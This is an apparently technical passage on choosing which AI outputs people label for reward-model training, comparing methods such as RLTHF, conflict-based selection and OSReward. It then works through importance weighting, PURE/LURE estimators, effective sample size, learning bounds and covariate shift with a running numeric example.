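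If an AI system labels everything first, people can concentrate on its likely mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLTHF*. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o chose the one it judged better, and the team trained a reward model on these choices. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was wrong more often where agreement was weak or absent, so the team directed the human labelling there. They trained the next reward model on these human labels and on AI-labelled pairs with strong agreement, then repeated the cycle.

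The experiments used two public datasets, HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless chat answers) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). With human labels on 6% of the chat pairs, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels on 7% of the summary pairs, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen labels on the chat data and 5.3 times as large on the summaries.

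Selection was only one of the ingredients. RLTHF also repeats each human label, usually four times, and leaves out AI-labelled pairs close to the doubtful region. Xu and colleagues tested what happens without these two steps, starting from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini:

| Accuracy after five rounds | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels only | 75.8% | 76.0% |
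| Targeted human labels, repeated, with doubtful AI labels left out | 87.7% | 83.7% |

On their own, the targeted labels added almost nothing, because a few corrected pairs cannot outweigh many wrong AI labels on similar pairs. The random baseline only mixed randomly chosen human labels into the AI labels, so the targeted method's large advantage over it may come largely from repetition and filtering. A fairer comparison would also use repetition and filtering with the random labels.

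Xu and colleagues collected no new labels. Their "human" labels came from the datasets, and they considered many of them wrong. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and flipped those that conflicted with its predictions, which changed 25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the resulting labels as the truth in all their experiments. One strength is that the test pairs were not selected for difficulty. However, the right answers depended partly on a reward model's predictions, which probably made them easier for another reward model to learn.

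Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, instead looked for disagreement between the policy and the reward model. In their method, SHF-CAS, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. The method puts the policy's probability of writing each answer and the reward model's score for it on a common scale, then compares them. A large gap means that the policy is likely to write an answer the reward model scores low, or the reverse. Prompts whose average gap exceeds a threshold get extra labelling.

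To create such conflicts, the team trained a small policy and an even smaller reward model on largely different parts of the same data. For the safety task, the two models' training data shared only one category of harm. Either a stronger reward model or GPT-4o provided the labels in place of humans. The table uses the stronger reward model's labels and compares results from the selected answers with results from the same number of randomly chosen ones. Lower scores are better for safety, and higher scores are better for helpfulness.

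| Task and conflict threshold | Random answers | High-conflict answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| Safety, 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| Safety, 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness, 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| Helpfulness, 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| Helpfulness, 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

High-conflict answers gave better results than random ones in every comparison. The highest thresholds gave the best results even though fewer answers qualified for labelling, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that strong conflicts are especially informative. But the random sets, which shrank along with the selected ones, also gave their best results at the highest thresholds. Random answers do not become more informative when there are fewer of them, so something other than conflict strength must have affected these scores.

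The policies answered ordinary test prompts from each dataset, but the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the answers, so a policy could score well by learning that model's quirks. The results with GPT-4o's labels ease this worry a little, because selection still beat random choice by a similar margin, but they do not show that people would have preferred the answers.

### Easy pairs and near-ties

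Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, found that training on easy comparisons consistently gave better results than training on hard ones, particularly for smaller models. They assumed access to an oracle, meaning a reward model whose scores count as the truth, and treated a pair of answers as easier when the gap between their scores was larger. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often worked as well as training on the full dataset, or better, and easy pairs kept their advantage when the estimated scores were noisy.

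One possible reason is that labels are more reliable when the two answers differ more in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reviewers prefer the better answer 95% of the time when its reward is higher by 3, but only 52% of the time when it is higher by 0.1, which is little better than a coin toss.

Zhao and Jun (2026) nevertheless argue for labeling near-ties in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They want a reward model that picks the better answer in every pair, so they see little point in asking about a pair once it is clear which answer is better. For each pair, their simpler method subtracts the size of the estimated difference in reward from the estimate's margin of error. The result is positive as long as the estimate is too uncertain to show which answer is better, and the method selects the pair with the highest result for labeling.

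They illustrate the benefit with 100 unrelated kinds of pair, of which 99 have a clear difference in reward of 1 and one has a small difference of 0.1. A rule that spreads labels almost evenly needs a number of labels proportional to 100 / 0.1², or 10,000. Their method needs a number proportional to 100 + 1 / 0.1², or 200, because it soon stops collecting labels for the 99 clear kinds. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

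Zhao and Jun also tested the method on existing human labels from the Anthropic chat data, choosing 50 pairs at a time. Over 50 random splits into training and test pairs, reward models trained on the pairs it chose predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other selection rules. Unlike most of the experiments described here, this one used human labels that no model had altered and test pairs that nobody had selected for difficulty. Its main limitation is that it trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Results may differ for a large network trained in full.

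The two findings are compatible. Wibisono and colleagues ranked pairs by their true gap, whereas Zhao and Jun chose pairs that the current reward model could not yet order, which can include pairs with a large true gap early in training. Risk is different from both criteria, so neither study shows whether high-risk segments make good training data. For example, an invented quotation may be high-risk but easy to judge once a reviewer looks it up. A reviewer may also find it hard to judge a slightly misleading summary that looks safe.

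### How the choice of test set affects the verdict

A reward model can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one (a false alarm). Training on selected errors can reduce missed errors but increase false alarms. Whether the model appears to improve depends on how many errors the test set contains.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for both kinds of mistake. The team studied AI judges that decide whether a software agent has completed a task, such as editing a file or booking something on a website. The judges were often too lenient, and their most common mistake was accepting incomplete tasks. To counter this, the team trained reward models called OS-Shepherd in two stages, first on nearly 100,000 judgements on which several strong AI judges agreed, and then on failed runs the team had selected because they looked like successes.

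The test set had 1,019 runs, 57% of them failures. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The smaller OS-Shepherd model caught 86.0% of the failures, up from 59.9% before training, but it accepted only 86.6% of the successful runs, down from 98.9%. Sun and colleagues did not measure the second stage separately, so the results don't show how much of either change came from the mined errors.

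On a test set where most runs fail, this trade is clearly worthwhile. The running example gives a different picture. Suppose a reward model for segments had the same rates, and it scored the policy's 1,000 segments, of which 952 are correct and 48 contain errors:

| Per 1,000 outputs | 57% wrong, as in the test set | 4.8% wrong, as in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught before training | 341 | 29 |
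| Errors caught after training | 490 | 41 |
| False alarms before training | 5 | 10 |
| False alarms after training | 58 | 128 |
| Accuracy before training | 77% | 97% |
| Accuracy after training | 86% | 87% |

Training raises the model's accuracy by nine points on the error-rich set but lowers it by ten points on ordinary segments. On the ordinary segments, the trained model catches 12 more errors but raises 118 more false alarms, and three out of four segments it rejects are actually correct. At these rates, the untrained model is more accurate whenever more than about 68% of outputs are correct. A developer might still prefer the trained model if a missed error does much more damage than a false alarm, but testing only on the error-rich set would not have shown the drop in accuracy on ordinary segments.

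Accuracy on an error-rich set can also mislead because a judge that rejects everything scores well. Sun and colleagues also built a harder set of 284 runs, about 70% of them failures. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had an accuracy of 69.7%, the same as a judge that rejected every run would get. Sun and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 69.7% on that measure, while rejecting every run would score 50%.

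Balanced accuracy does not depend on the mix of successes and failures, but it gives equal weight to catching errors and avoiding false alarms. In the running example, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate means about ten more wrongly rejected segments, while a one-point drop in the share of errors caught means half a segment more is missed. The ProcessBench score has a similar limitation. It combines success on flawed solutions with success on correct ones, so it penalises false alarms, but not in proportion to how often they would occur in ordinary use.

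A reward model that raises more false alarms after training may have become stricter without getting worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Sun and colleagues found that, on three earlier benchmarks for software agents, OS-Shepherd caught more failures and recognised somewhat fewer successes, while its balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat. Developers can correct excess strictness by moving the cut-off for rejection, which requires only a modest random sample of labelled outputs. But moving the cut-off will not help if the reward model has never learned to distinguish ordinary correct segments from subtle errors.

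The correct examples in an error-rich test may also be few and unrepresentative. If developers build the test from high-risk segments, its correct segments are ones that looked suspicious, and it includes few ordinary sentences. Even if the correct segments were drawn at random, a reward model that raised no false alarms on 100 of them could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%. On the 952 correct segments in the running example, that rate would produce about 29 false alarms, compared with 48 real errors.

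## Importance-weighted training losses and their variance

Most of the reward models described so far learned from unweighted labels. Importance weights correct the training loss on average over many possible draws of labels. But a developer trains on only one draw, and a few heavily weighted labels in it can determine what the reward model learns.

### Why the weighted loss is unbiased

Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on segment i for a reward model with parameters θ, and let πᵢ be the segment's inclusion probability. Let Sᵢ equal 1 if a reviewer labels the segment and 0 otherwise. Over N segments, the weighted loss is

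weighted loss = (1/N) × Σ (Sᵢ / πᵢ) × ℓᵢ(θ)

Over repeated draws, Sᵢ averages πᵢ. If θ is fixed and every πᵢ is above zero, then

average weighted loss = (1/N) × Σ (πᵢ / πᵢ) × ℓᵢ(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ(θ) = population risk

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) presents a common version of this result that assumes the chance of selection depends only on the model's inputs. That assumption is unnecessary when the selection probabilities are recorded, as the lookup example showed. The cancellation fails once training has used the labels to choose θ, which causes the overfitting bias mentioned earlier.

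Without overlap, some segments can never be chosen, and the average is too low by (1/N) × the sum of their losses. This shortfall is fixed for an error rate, but for a training loss it changes with θ, so it can hide the difference between a good model and a bad one.

Suppose again that reviewers read only the 100 high-risk segments. Reward model A correctly predicts a 30% chance of error for high-risk segments and 2% for low-risk ones. Reward model B predicts 30% for everything. Under log loss, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, both have a weighted loss of 0.06, but A's population risk is 0.15 and B's is 0.40. The weighted loss therefore gives no basis for choosing A over B, even with more high-risk labels.

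### Labelling one segment at a time

Many active learning methods pick one segment, get its label, update their scores and pick again, never choosing the same segment twice. Let qₘ be the probability of the pick made at step m, given the earlier picks. The obvious weight is wₘ = 1 / (N × qₘ).

Averaging the weighted losses over M labels gives a biased estimate, because each step samples only from the segments that are still unlabelled and so leaves out the losses already found. If a team labelled the whole pool in random order, this estimate would be about half the true average loss.

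Farquhar and colleagues correct this with an estimator called PURE (plain unbiased risk estimator). Writing ℓ₍ₘ₎ for the loss on the segment picked at step m, they compute

aₘ = wₘ × ℓ₍ₘ₎ + (1/N) × (sum of the losses on the m − 1 segments labelled earlier)

The weighted term estimates the contribution of the segments that were unlabelled before step m, and the sum adds the losses already known. Each aₘ is an unbiased estimate on its own, and PURE is the average of all M estimates.

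PURE gives early labels too much influence, because later steps count them again. If a team picks 100 of 1,000 segments purely at random, the first label gets a total weight of 1.099 and the last 0.901, although neither tells the team more than the other. The levelled version, LURE, removes this imbalance:

LURE = (1/M) × Σ vₘ × ℓ₍ₘ₎

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1]

The leading 1 is the weight in an ordinary average. The square bracket compares qₘ with 1/(N − m + 1), the chance that a random pick would have given each remaining segment. It is zero if the two are equal, negative if the rule made the segment more likely to be picked, and positive if the rule made it less likely. The fraction (N − M)/(N − m) scales the correction down for early labels, because later steps count them again without correction. The fraction reaches zero when the team labels the whole pool,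 so every label then has a weight of 1.

For the 50th of 100 picks from 1,000 segments, the fraction is 0.95. A segment five times as likely to be picked as under random selection gets a weight of 0.24, and one a fifth as likely gets 4.8. LURE weights average 1, so they are smaller than the weights in the running example, where a weight of 45 corresponds to a LURE weight of 4.5. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE has lower variance than PURE under a mild condition on the selection rule, and they recommend LURE in every case.

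### Sampling in proportion to the loss

Weighting can make an estimate less noisy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that both estimators are exactly right, after any number of labels, if the rule picks each remaining segment with probability proportional to its loss. Suppose four segments have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.25. The rule picks the last segment with probability 0.4, so its weight is 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 and its weighted loss is 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25. If the rule picks the first segment instead, the weight is 1/(4 × 0.1) = 2.5 and the weighted loss is also 0.25.

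Nobody can sample this way, because the losses depend on labels that nobody has yet. The theorem still shows that weighted estimates are precise when segments with high losses have high inclusion probabilities and therefore low weights. For an error rate, the "loss" is 1 for a wrong segment and 0 for a correct one, so a good risk score tends to give high-loss segments high inclusion probabilities. A reward model's loss, however, measures the model's own mistakes. It is low for an invented quotation that the model already rejects, even though the quotation is high-risk, and high for a subtle error that the model accepts in an ordinary sentence with a low risk score. Sampling by risk can therefore give a precise estimate of the error rate but a noisy training loss.

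Training also relies on gradients, which measure how the loss changes as each parameter changes. Farquhar and colleagues note that the best probabilities for sampling segments to estimate a gradient are proportional to the gradient's absolute size on each segment, and that these probabilities differ between parameters. No single sampling rule is best for every parameter because, for example, labels on dates are useful for a parameter that affects only how the model scores dates, but not for one that affects only how it scores quotations.

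### How variable the weighted estimate is

In the running example, suppose reviewers find the expected 24 high-risk errors. The estimated error rate then depends on the 20 low-risk labels:

| Errors among the 20 low-risk labels | Chance | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 3.0% |
| One | 28% | 7.5% |
| Two | 5% | 12.0% |

None of these is close to the true rate of 4.8%. The standard deviation of the estimate is 2.8 percentage points, and more than 99% of the variance comes from the 20 low-risk labels.

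A reward model trained on these labels has the same problem, but worse, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples. When a single low-risk error does appear, it has more weight than the 24 high-risk errors combined. If that error is in a sentence about a bridge, a flexible reward model may learn to penalise sentences about bridges.

van Tulder and Loog produced such a failure on purpose. They surrounded two dense clusters of points with a thin ring of outliers, whose labels were the opposite of the nearest cluster's. One type of classifier did consistently worse with weighted, actively chosen labels than with random ones, and in many runs a single heavily weighted outlier had thrown it off. The effect was hard to trigger. It needed just the right density of outliers, and two linear classifiers did not suffer from it.

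The effective sample size summarises the cost of uneven weights:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the running example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 40,625, or about 25. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) divides this by the number of labels and reports a percentage, here 25%. The formula is a rule of thumb because it uses only the weights. For a quantity unrelated to risk, the 100 labels give about as precise an estimate as 25 random ones would. For the error rate, they are about as precise as 55 random labels, because the risk score sent more checks to the group with more errors.

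Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that, in large samples, weighting on more features never raises the effective sample size and usually lowers it. In their example, the training and target data differ by the same amount λ in each of d independent features, and the effective share of the sample is e^(−dλ²). With λ = 0.5, this share is 78% for one feature and 8% for ten. A selection rule that varies its probabilities by topic, source and length as well as risk can therefore make the effective sample much smaller, even if the added features are unrelated to errors.

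### Learning bounds with large weights

A learning bound limits how far the training loss can lie from the population risk, with a stated confidence. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derive such bounds for known weights and losses between 0 and 1. They scale the weights to average 1, which gives 0.125 and 4.5 in the running example. If training chooses among K possible models using n labels, the main term of their bound is

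√( 2 × d₂ × (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d₂ is the average squared weight, about 4.1 in the running example. Dividing n by d₂ gives 25, the same effective sample size as before. Maia Polo and Vicente use this link to justify effective sample size as a diagnostic for training.

| Main term of the bound, 100 labels, 95% confidence | Equal weights | Weights in the running example |
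|---|---|---|
| One model, fixed in advance | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Best of a million models | 0.58 | 1.17 |

The weights double the term in both rows. The result is still a usable limit for one fixed model, but for a choice among a million models it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case limits for independent draws, and actual errors are usually much smaller. Still, the limits show why weights that are tolerable for estimating one number can be too noisy for choosing a model.

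Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which means that a sharper proof could not remove the dependence on d₂ altogether. Under mild conditions, some model's weighted loss will differ from its population risk by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)) with a fixed positive probability. That probability is only about 0.1% in their proof, so the bound is more useful for showing how the error depends on d₂ and n than for estimating how large it will be.

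Some selection rules put no upper limit on the weights. If a team uses the risk score as the inclusion probability, a segment with a score of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) note that unlimited weights can make the variance infinite. Cortes and colleagues show that learning is still possible if the average squared weight is finite, although their guarantee then improves more slowly with the number of labels. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) illustrates why with two bell curves whose centres differ slightly, where the weights grow without limit far from the centre but almost no data fall there. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) proves similar guarantees under a weaker condition, which can hold even when the average squared weight is infinite.

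When that average is infinite, weighting can fail badly. In one test by Cortes and colleagues, the training data covered a much narrower region than the target data, and a classifier trained with the correct weights still had an error rate near 50% after 5,000 examples. In a related case, they calculate that the weight of the most extreme example grows almost in proportion to the sample size, so adding labels barely reduces its influence.

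### Capping, normalising and tempering the weights

Developers can reduce the variance by making the weights less extreme, for example by capping them at a fixed limit. With a cap of 10 in the running example, the high-risk weights stay at 1.25 and the low-risk weights fall from 45 to 10. The expected weighted error count is then 24 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 10 = 34, which gives an estimated error rate of 3.4% instead of 4.8%.

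Capping the weights can make the estimate more accurate when the sample is small. The capped estimate is 1.4 points too low on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.7 points, so its typical (root-mean-square) error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for full weights. With four times as many segments and labels, the typical errors would be about equal. Beyond that, full weights would be more accurate, because the bias from capping does not shrink as the data grow.

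Normalising divides each weight by the sum of the weights. This corrects for chance variation in how many segments of each kind the reviewers receive. If each segment is selected independently, reviewers might get 78 high-risk and 25 low-risk segments instead of 80 and 20. The weights then add up to 1,222.5 instead of 1,000, so the estimated loss of a model with the same loss on every segment is 22% too high. Normalising removes this error but introduces a small bias. Cortes and colleagues show that normalised and ordinary weights are close with high probability if the average squared weight is finite, but a single large weight can still dominate the estimate.

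With exactly 80 and 20 labels, the full weights always add up to 1,000, so normalising changes nothing. The capped weights add up to only 300, so normalising them turns the 34 weighted errors into an estimate of 34/300, or 11.3%. This is more than twice the true rate, whereas the capped estimate was too low before normalising.

The 11.3% figure also applies to training. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change which parameters minimise the weighted loss, so training on capped weights gives the same model as training on capped and normalised weights, unless the developer adds a penalty on the parameters or keeps a fixed step size. A reward model that cannot distinguish the risk groups therefore learns an error rate of 11.3%. Capping the weights thus makes the estimated error rate too low but causes the trained model to overestimate how often errors occur.

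Tempering raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 keeps the full weights and a power of 0 removes them. Kimura and Hino compare this with relative weights, which replace a weight w, scaled to average 1, with w / (1 − λ + λw), and so never exceed 1/λ. They describe full weights as unbiased but numerically unstable, and both alternatives as more stable but biased. In the running example, the options compare as follows:

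| Weights | Low-risk weight ÷ high-risk weight | High-risk share of total weight | Error rate learned if the model cannot tell the groups apart | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 36 | 10% | 4.8% | 25 |
| Capped at 10 | 8 | 33% | 11.3% | 42 |
| Relative, λ = 0.5 | 7.4 | 35% | 11.9% | 44 |
| Tempered, λ = 0.5 | 6 | 40% | 13.2% | 50 |
| None | 1 | 80% | 24.4% | 100 |

Each row of the table has a larger effective sample than the row above it because the reward model trains on a population with more high-risk segments than the policy produces. The learned error rates are averages over many draws.

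The best compromise depends on the data. Cortes and colleagues tried capping on the classification task described above, but with a less narrow training region. Capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then the results got worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. Recorded inclusion probabilities give correct weights, which is a reason to be cautious about capping in risk-based checking. In the same test, they got better results by sorting the weights into bins, replacing each weight with its bin's average, and choosing the number of bins by cross-validation (testing each option on held-out parts of the data). The classifier then needed fewer examples than with full weights.

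*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) avoids choosing a single power for the importance weights. It fits a linear model for each of several powers and combines their predictions, using labelled training data and unlabelled target data to decide how much each model counts. The paper proves that, when a linear model cannot represent the true relation, the combination does as well as the best weighted average of those models, given enough data. It reports competitive results in simulations and on one real dataset. The theory covers only linear models with a fixed number of features, so it gives little reason to expect the same result for a reward model built on a large network.

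### Setting a minimum inclusion probability

Capping, tempering and normalising change the weights after review. Setting a minimum inclusion probability before review prevents large weights and keeps the weighted loss unbiased, but reviewers then spend more time on segments that are probably correct. The table compares four ways to allocate 100 checks in the running example, all with full weights.

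| High-risk / low-risk checks | Expected errors found | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 24.4 | 25 | 2.8 points |
| 55 / 45 | 17.4 | 55 | 1.9 points |
| 27 / 73 | 9.6 | 87 | 1.6 points |
| Random, about 10 / 90 | 4.8 | 100 | 2.0 points |

A minimum probability of 5% requires 45 low-risk checks and reduces the largest weight from 45 to 20. Reviewers would find seven fewer errors on average, but the chance that they find no low-risk error falls from about 66% to 39%.

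The original 80/20 split estimates the error rate less precisely than purely random checks do. It checks high-risk segments 36 times as often as low-risk ones. The most precise split gives 27% of checks to high-risk segments, which checks them only 3.3 times as often. A team that prefers the 80/20 split needs another reason for it, such as catching errors before publication or collecting many examples of errors for training. Full weights partly cancel the training benefit because they reduce the influence of the high-risk labels to a tenth of the total.

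Teams can also leave the design alone and lower the variance with predicted labels, as doubly robust losses do.

### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, choose the inclusion probabilities so that large weights do little harm to training. For each unlabelled example in turn, their method computes a probability p, requests the label with that probability, and weights the labelled example by 1/p. It then chooses the model with the lowest weighted loss.

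If every example has at least some minimum probability p of being labeled, the method eventually finds the best available model, even if no available model fits the data perfectly. However, the guarantee allows for up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary training needs, which is 200 times as many when p is 10%.

Making p depend on how much the plausible models disagree gives a better guarantee. The method keeps every candidate model whose weighted loss so far is close to the lowest. For each new example, it sets p to the largest difference in loss between any two of these models under any possible label.

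Choosing a model only requires comparing the candidates' losses, so the variance can be controlled by labelling each example with a probability p that is at least the difference between any two candidates' losses on it. A labelled example has weight 1/p, which keeps the weighted difference to at most 1. Very large weights can occur only where the candidates' losses are almost equal, so they multiply only small differences.

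Risk-based checking has no such safeguard. Suppose one candidate reward model gives a low-risk segment a 1% chance of error and another gives it 90%. If the segment turns out to be wrong, their squared losses are 0.98 and 0.01. With a weight of 45, this one label shifts the gap between the models' total losses by almost 44. The disagreement rule would have checked the segment with probability p = 0.97, so the weight would have been 1.03 and the shift about 1.

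The same rule can give a segment no chance of review if all the remaining candidates have the same loss on it. This does not affect which candidate training selects, because the segment adds the same amount to each one's loss. But skipping the segment would bias an estimate of the error rate, since all the candidates may be wrong about it.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested a simpler version that restores a minimum p, set at 10%, so no weight exceeds 10. It trains ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data, then measures their disagreement on each new example to set p. On five standard datasets, it requested between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error rate ranged from 3.1 points lower than that of ordinary training to 0.8 points higher. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the full method matched ordinary training with less than a third of the labels.

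Ordinary training used all the labels in these comparisons, so the results do not show how well training on an equally small random sample would have worked. The models were also small. For a large reward model, a team cannot list all the plausible parameter settings and would have to approximate the disagreement among them, for example with several output layers, as ActPRM does.

In the decision-tree experiments, Beygelzimer and colleagues kept each labelled example with a probability proportional to its weight, then trained on the examples they kept without weighting the loss. In the running example, this would keep all 20 low-risk labels but only about two of the 80 high-risk ones. Of the 24.4 errors that reviewers expect to find, about one would remain in the training set.

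## When an unweighted fit is already correct

Importance weights add variance, but a developer can sometimes leave them out. Shimodaira (2000) worked out the conditions for this in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

His result concerns covariate shift, where the mix of inputs differs between the labelled data and the population, but the chance of an error for any given input is the same in both. Risk-based checking fits this description if the selection rule uses only information that the reward model also receives. It then matters whether the reward model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true chance of error for every input, or misspecified, meaning that no setting does.

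Shimodaira found that, in large samples, unweighted training is the best choice for a well-specified model, and weights only add noise. A misspecified model trained without weights learns the best fit to the checked segments. For such a model, the best weight for each input is its frequency in the population divided by its frequency in the labelled data. In risk-based checking, this ratio is the importance weight up to a constant.

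### Two reward models trained on the same labels

Suppose one reward model in the running example takes each segment's risk group as input and can learn a separate error rate for each group. Another doesn't have the risk group as input and must predict the same rate for every segment. The table shows the rates each model learns on average from the 80 high-risk and 20 low-risk labels, with the resulting log loss.

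| Reward model | Learned error rate | Loss on checked segments | Loss on all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the group, with or without weights | 30% and 2% | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Cannot see it, no weights | 24.4% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Cannot see it, full weights | 4.8% | 0.78 | 0.19 |

Weights make no difference to the first model. Tian (2024) gives a short proof of the general result in *Lecture 3*, considering one kind of input at a time. A prediction of 30% has the lowest average log loss on high-risk segments, whether reviewers check 80 of them or eight, and a prediction of 2% has the lowest on low-risk segments. A parameter setting that is best for every kind of segment is also best for any mixture of them.

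The second model's estimate has to fall between 30% and 2%, and the mix of labels determines where. Weighting changes that mix from the one reviewers saw to the one in the policy's output. This raises the model's loss on checked segments from 0.56 to 0.78, so a developer who tests only on held-out checked segments would choose the unweighted version, which is much worse on the policy's ordinary output.

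Even with weights, the second model predicts a 4.8% chance of error for a high-risk segment when the true chance is 30%. Adding the risk group to the model's inputs would help more than weighting if a developer mainly wants to catch errors in high-risk segments.

### Slightly wrong models and small samples

Shimodaira's two results hold in the limit of many labels. For moderate samples, he places the best weights between no weighting and full weighting, and chooses them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss. The table below uses the single-rate model to illustrate why. The low-risk error rate stays at 2% while the high-risk rate varies, and reviewers again check 80 and 20 segments. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance between the learned rate and the true overall rate.

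| High-risk error rate | True overall rate | Average rate learned without weights | Typical error without weights | Typical error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 3% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 6% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 3.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 30% | 4.8% | 24.4% | 19.7 points | 2.8 points |

In the first row, a single rate is correct, and weights more than triple the typical error. In the second row, the model is misspecified, but so slightly that weights still add more error than they remove. Weights clearly help only in the last row, though they would also help in the middle rows with many more segments and labels.

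Developers rarely know which row describes their case. The averaging method of Zhang and colleagues partly avoids this problem by combining linear models trained with different powers of the weights. If the linear model is correct, every power gives the same answer in large samples, and the method puts nearly all of its averaging weight on models close to the unweighted one.

### What the theorems assume about overlap

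Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, compare unweighted training with every other possible method, using a finite number of labels. For a well-specified model with d parameters, they prove that minimising the unweighted log loss on n labels gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

excess loss ≤ constant × Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n

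The excess loss is the trained model's population risk minus the lowest achievable risk. I_S is the Fisher information matrix of the labelled data, which measures how precisely the labels determine the parameters. I_T is the same matrix for the population, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an average excess loss below a fiftieth of Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n. Unweighted training is therefore minimax optimal, meaning that no other method improves on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

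The unweighted fit is optimal only among fits to the labels that the team collected. For the reward model that sees the risk group, the trace is 0.1/0.8 + 0.9/0.2, or about 4.6. With 100 random labels, it would be 2. In large samples, even the best fit to the 80/20 labels therefore has about 2.3 times the excess loss of the best fit to random labels. Weights cannot reduce this, because they multiply all the labels in a group by the same number.

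The theorem sets no limit on how rare a kind of segment can be among the labels, but it requires I_S to be invertible, so the labels must carry some information about every parameter. The model with a separate rate for each group fails this condition if reviewers check no low-risk segments. A model that fits a straight line to the risk score can meet it with labels from high scores alone, because the line also gives predictions for low scores. Those predictions depend on the true relation being a line, and there are no low-score labels to test that assumption.

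Ge and colleagues prove that in some cases where the model is misspecified, unweighted training converges to the wrong answer and weighted training to the right one. Their error bound for weighted training assumes that the weights have an upper limit, and their proof that weighting is minimax optimal covers only a specially constructed combination of model and data. The guarantee for weighted training is therefore much narrower than the one for unweighted training.

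Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues extend the theory to nonparametric models, whose complexity can grow with the data, in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023). They study kernel ridge regression, which fits a function by least squares with a penalty on complexity. The kernel determines which functions the model can represent, from straight lines to very flexible curves. With more labels, the unweighted fit approaches the representable function closest to the truth on the training mix, while the weighted fit approaches the one closest to the truth on the population.

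Their error bound for unweighted training includes the distance between these two functions, and collecting more labels does not reduce that distance. The distance is zero if the model can represent the true function, or if it can approximate any function as closely as one likes. Otherwise, even a nonparametric model may need weights. A model with an additive kernel, for example, sums the separate effects of its inputs and can miss interactions between them.

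For the weighted fit, Gogolashvili and colleagues assume that the training data cover the whole population and that very large weights are rare enough. The unweighted fit needs no condition on the weights themselves, but its bound contains a factor √G that grows with the mismatch between the two mixes. The bound holds if no kind of input is more than G times as common in the population as in the labelled data. In the running example, low-risk segments are 90% of the population and 20% of the labels, so G is 4.5. This makes the bound about twice as large as without the mismatch.

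### The same argument among survey statisticians

Survey statisticians have long disagreed about whether regressions need sampling weights. Gelman (2007) opens *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* by calling survey weighting "a mess" and prefers to include every important variable that affects selection in the model. The analyst fits this larger model without weights, then averages its predictions over the known make-up of the population. In the running example, the model learns 30% and 2%, and the average is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%, the same as with weights.

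Weighting and regression can also give different answers. Gelman reports two estimates, from a city survey, of how much the share of New York adults in good or excellent health rose between 1999 and 2001. The estimate was 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.4) from weighted averages and 6.6 points (standard error 1.4) from a regression that controlled for the variables used in the weights. Adding variables and their interactions soon produces thousands of groups with few respondents each, and Gelman concedes that he has no practical general solution.

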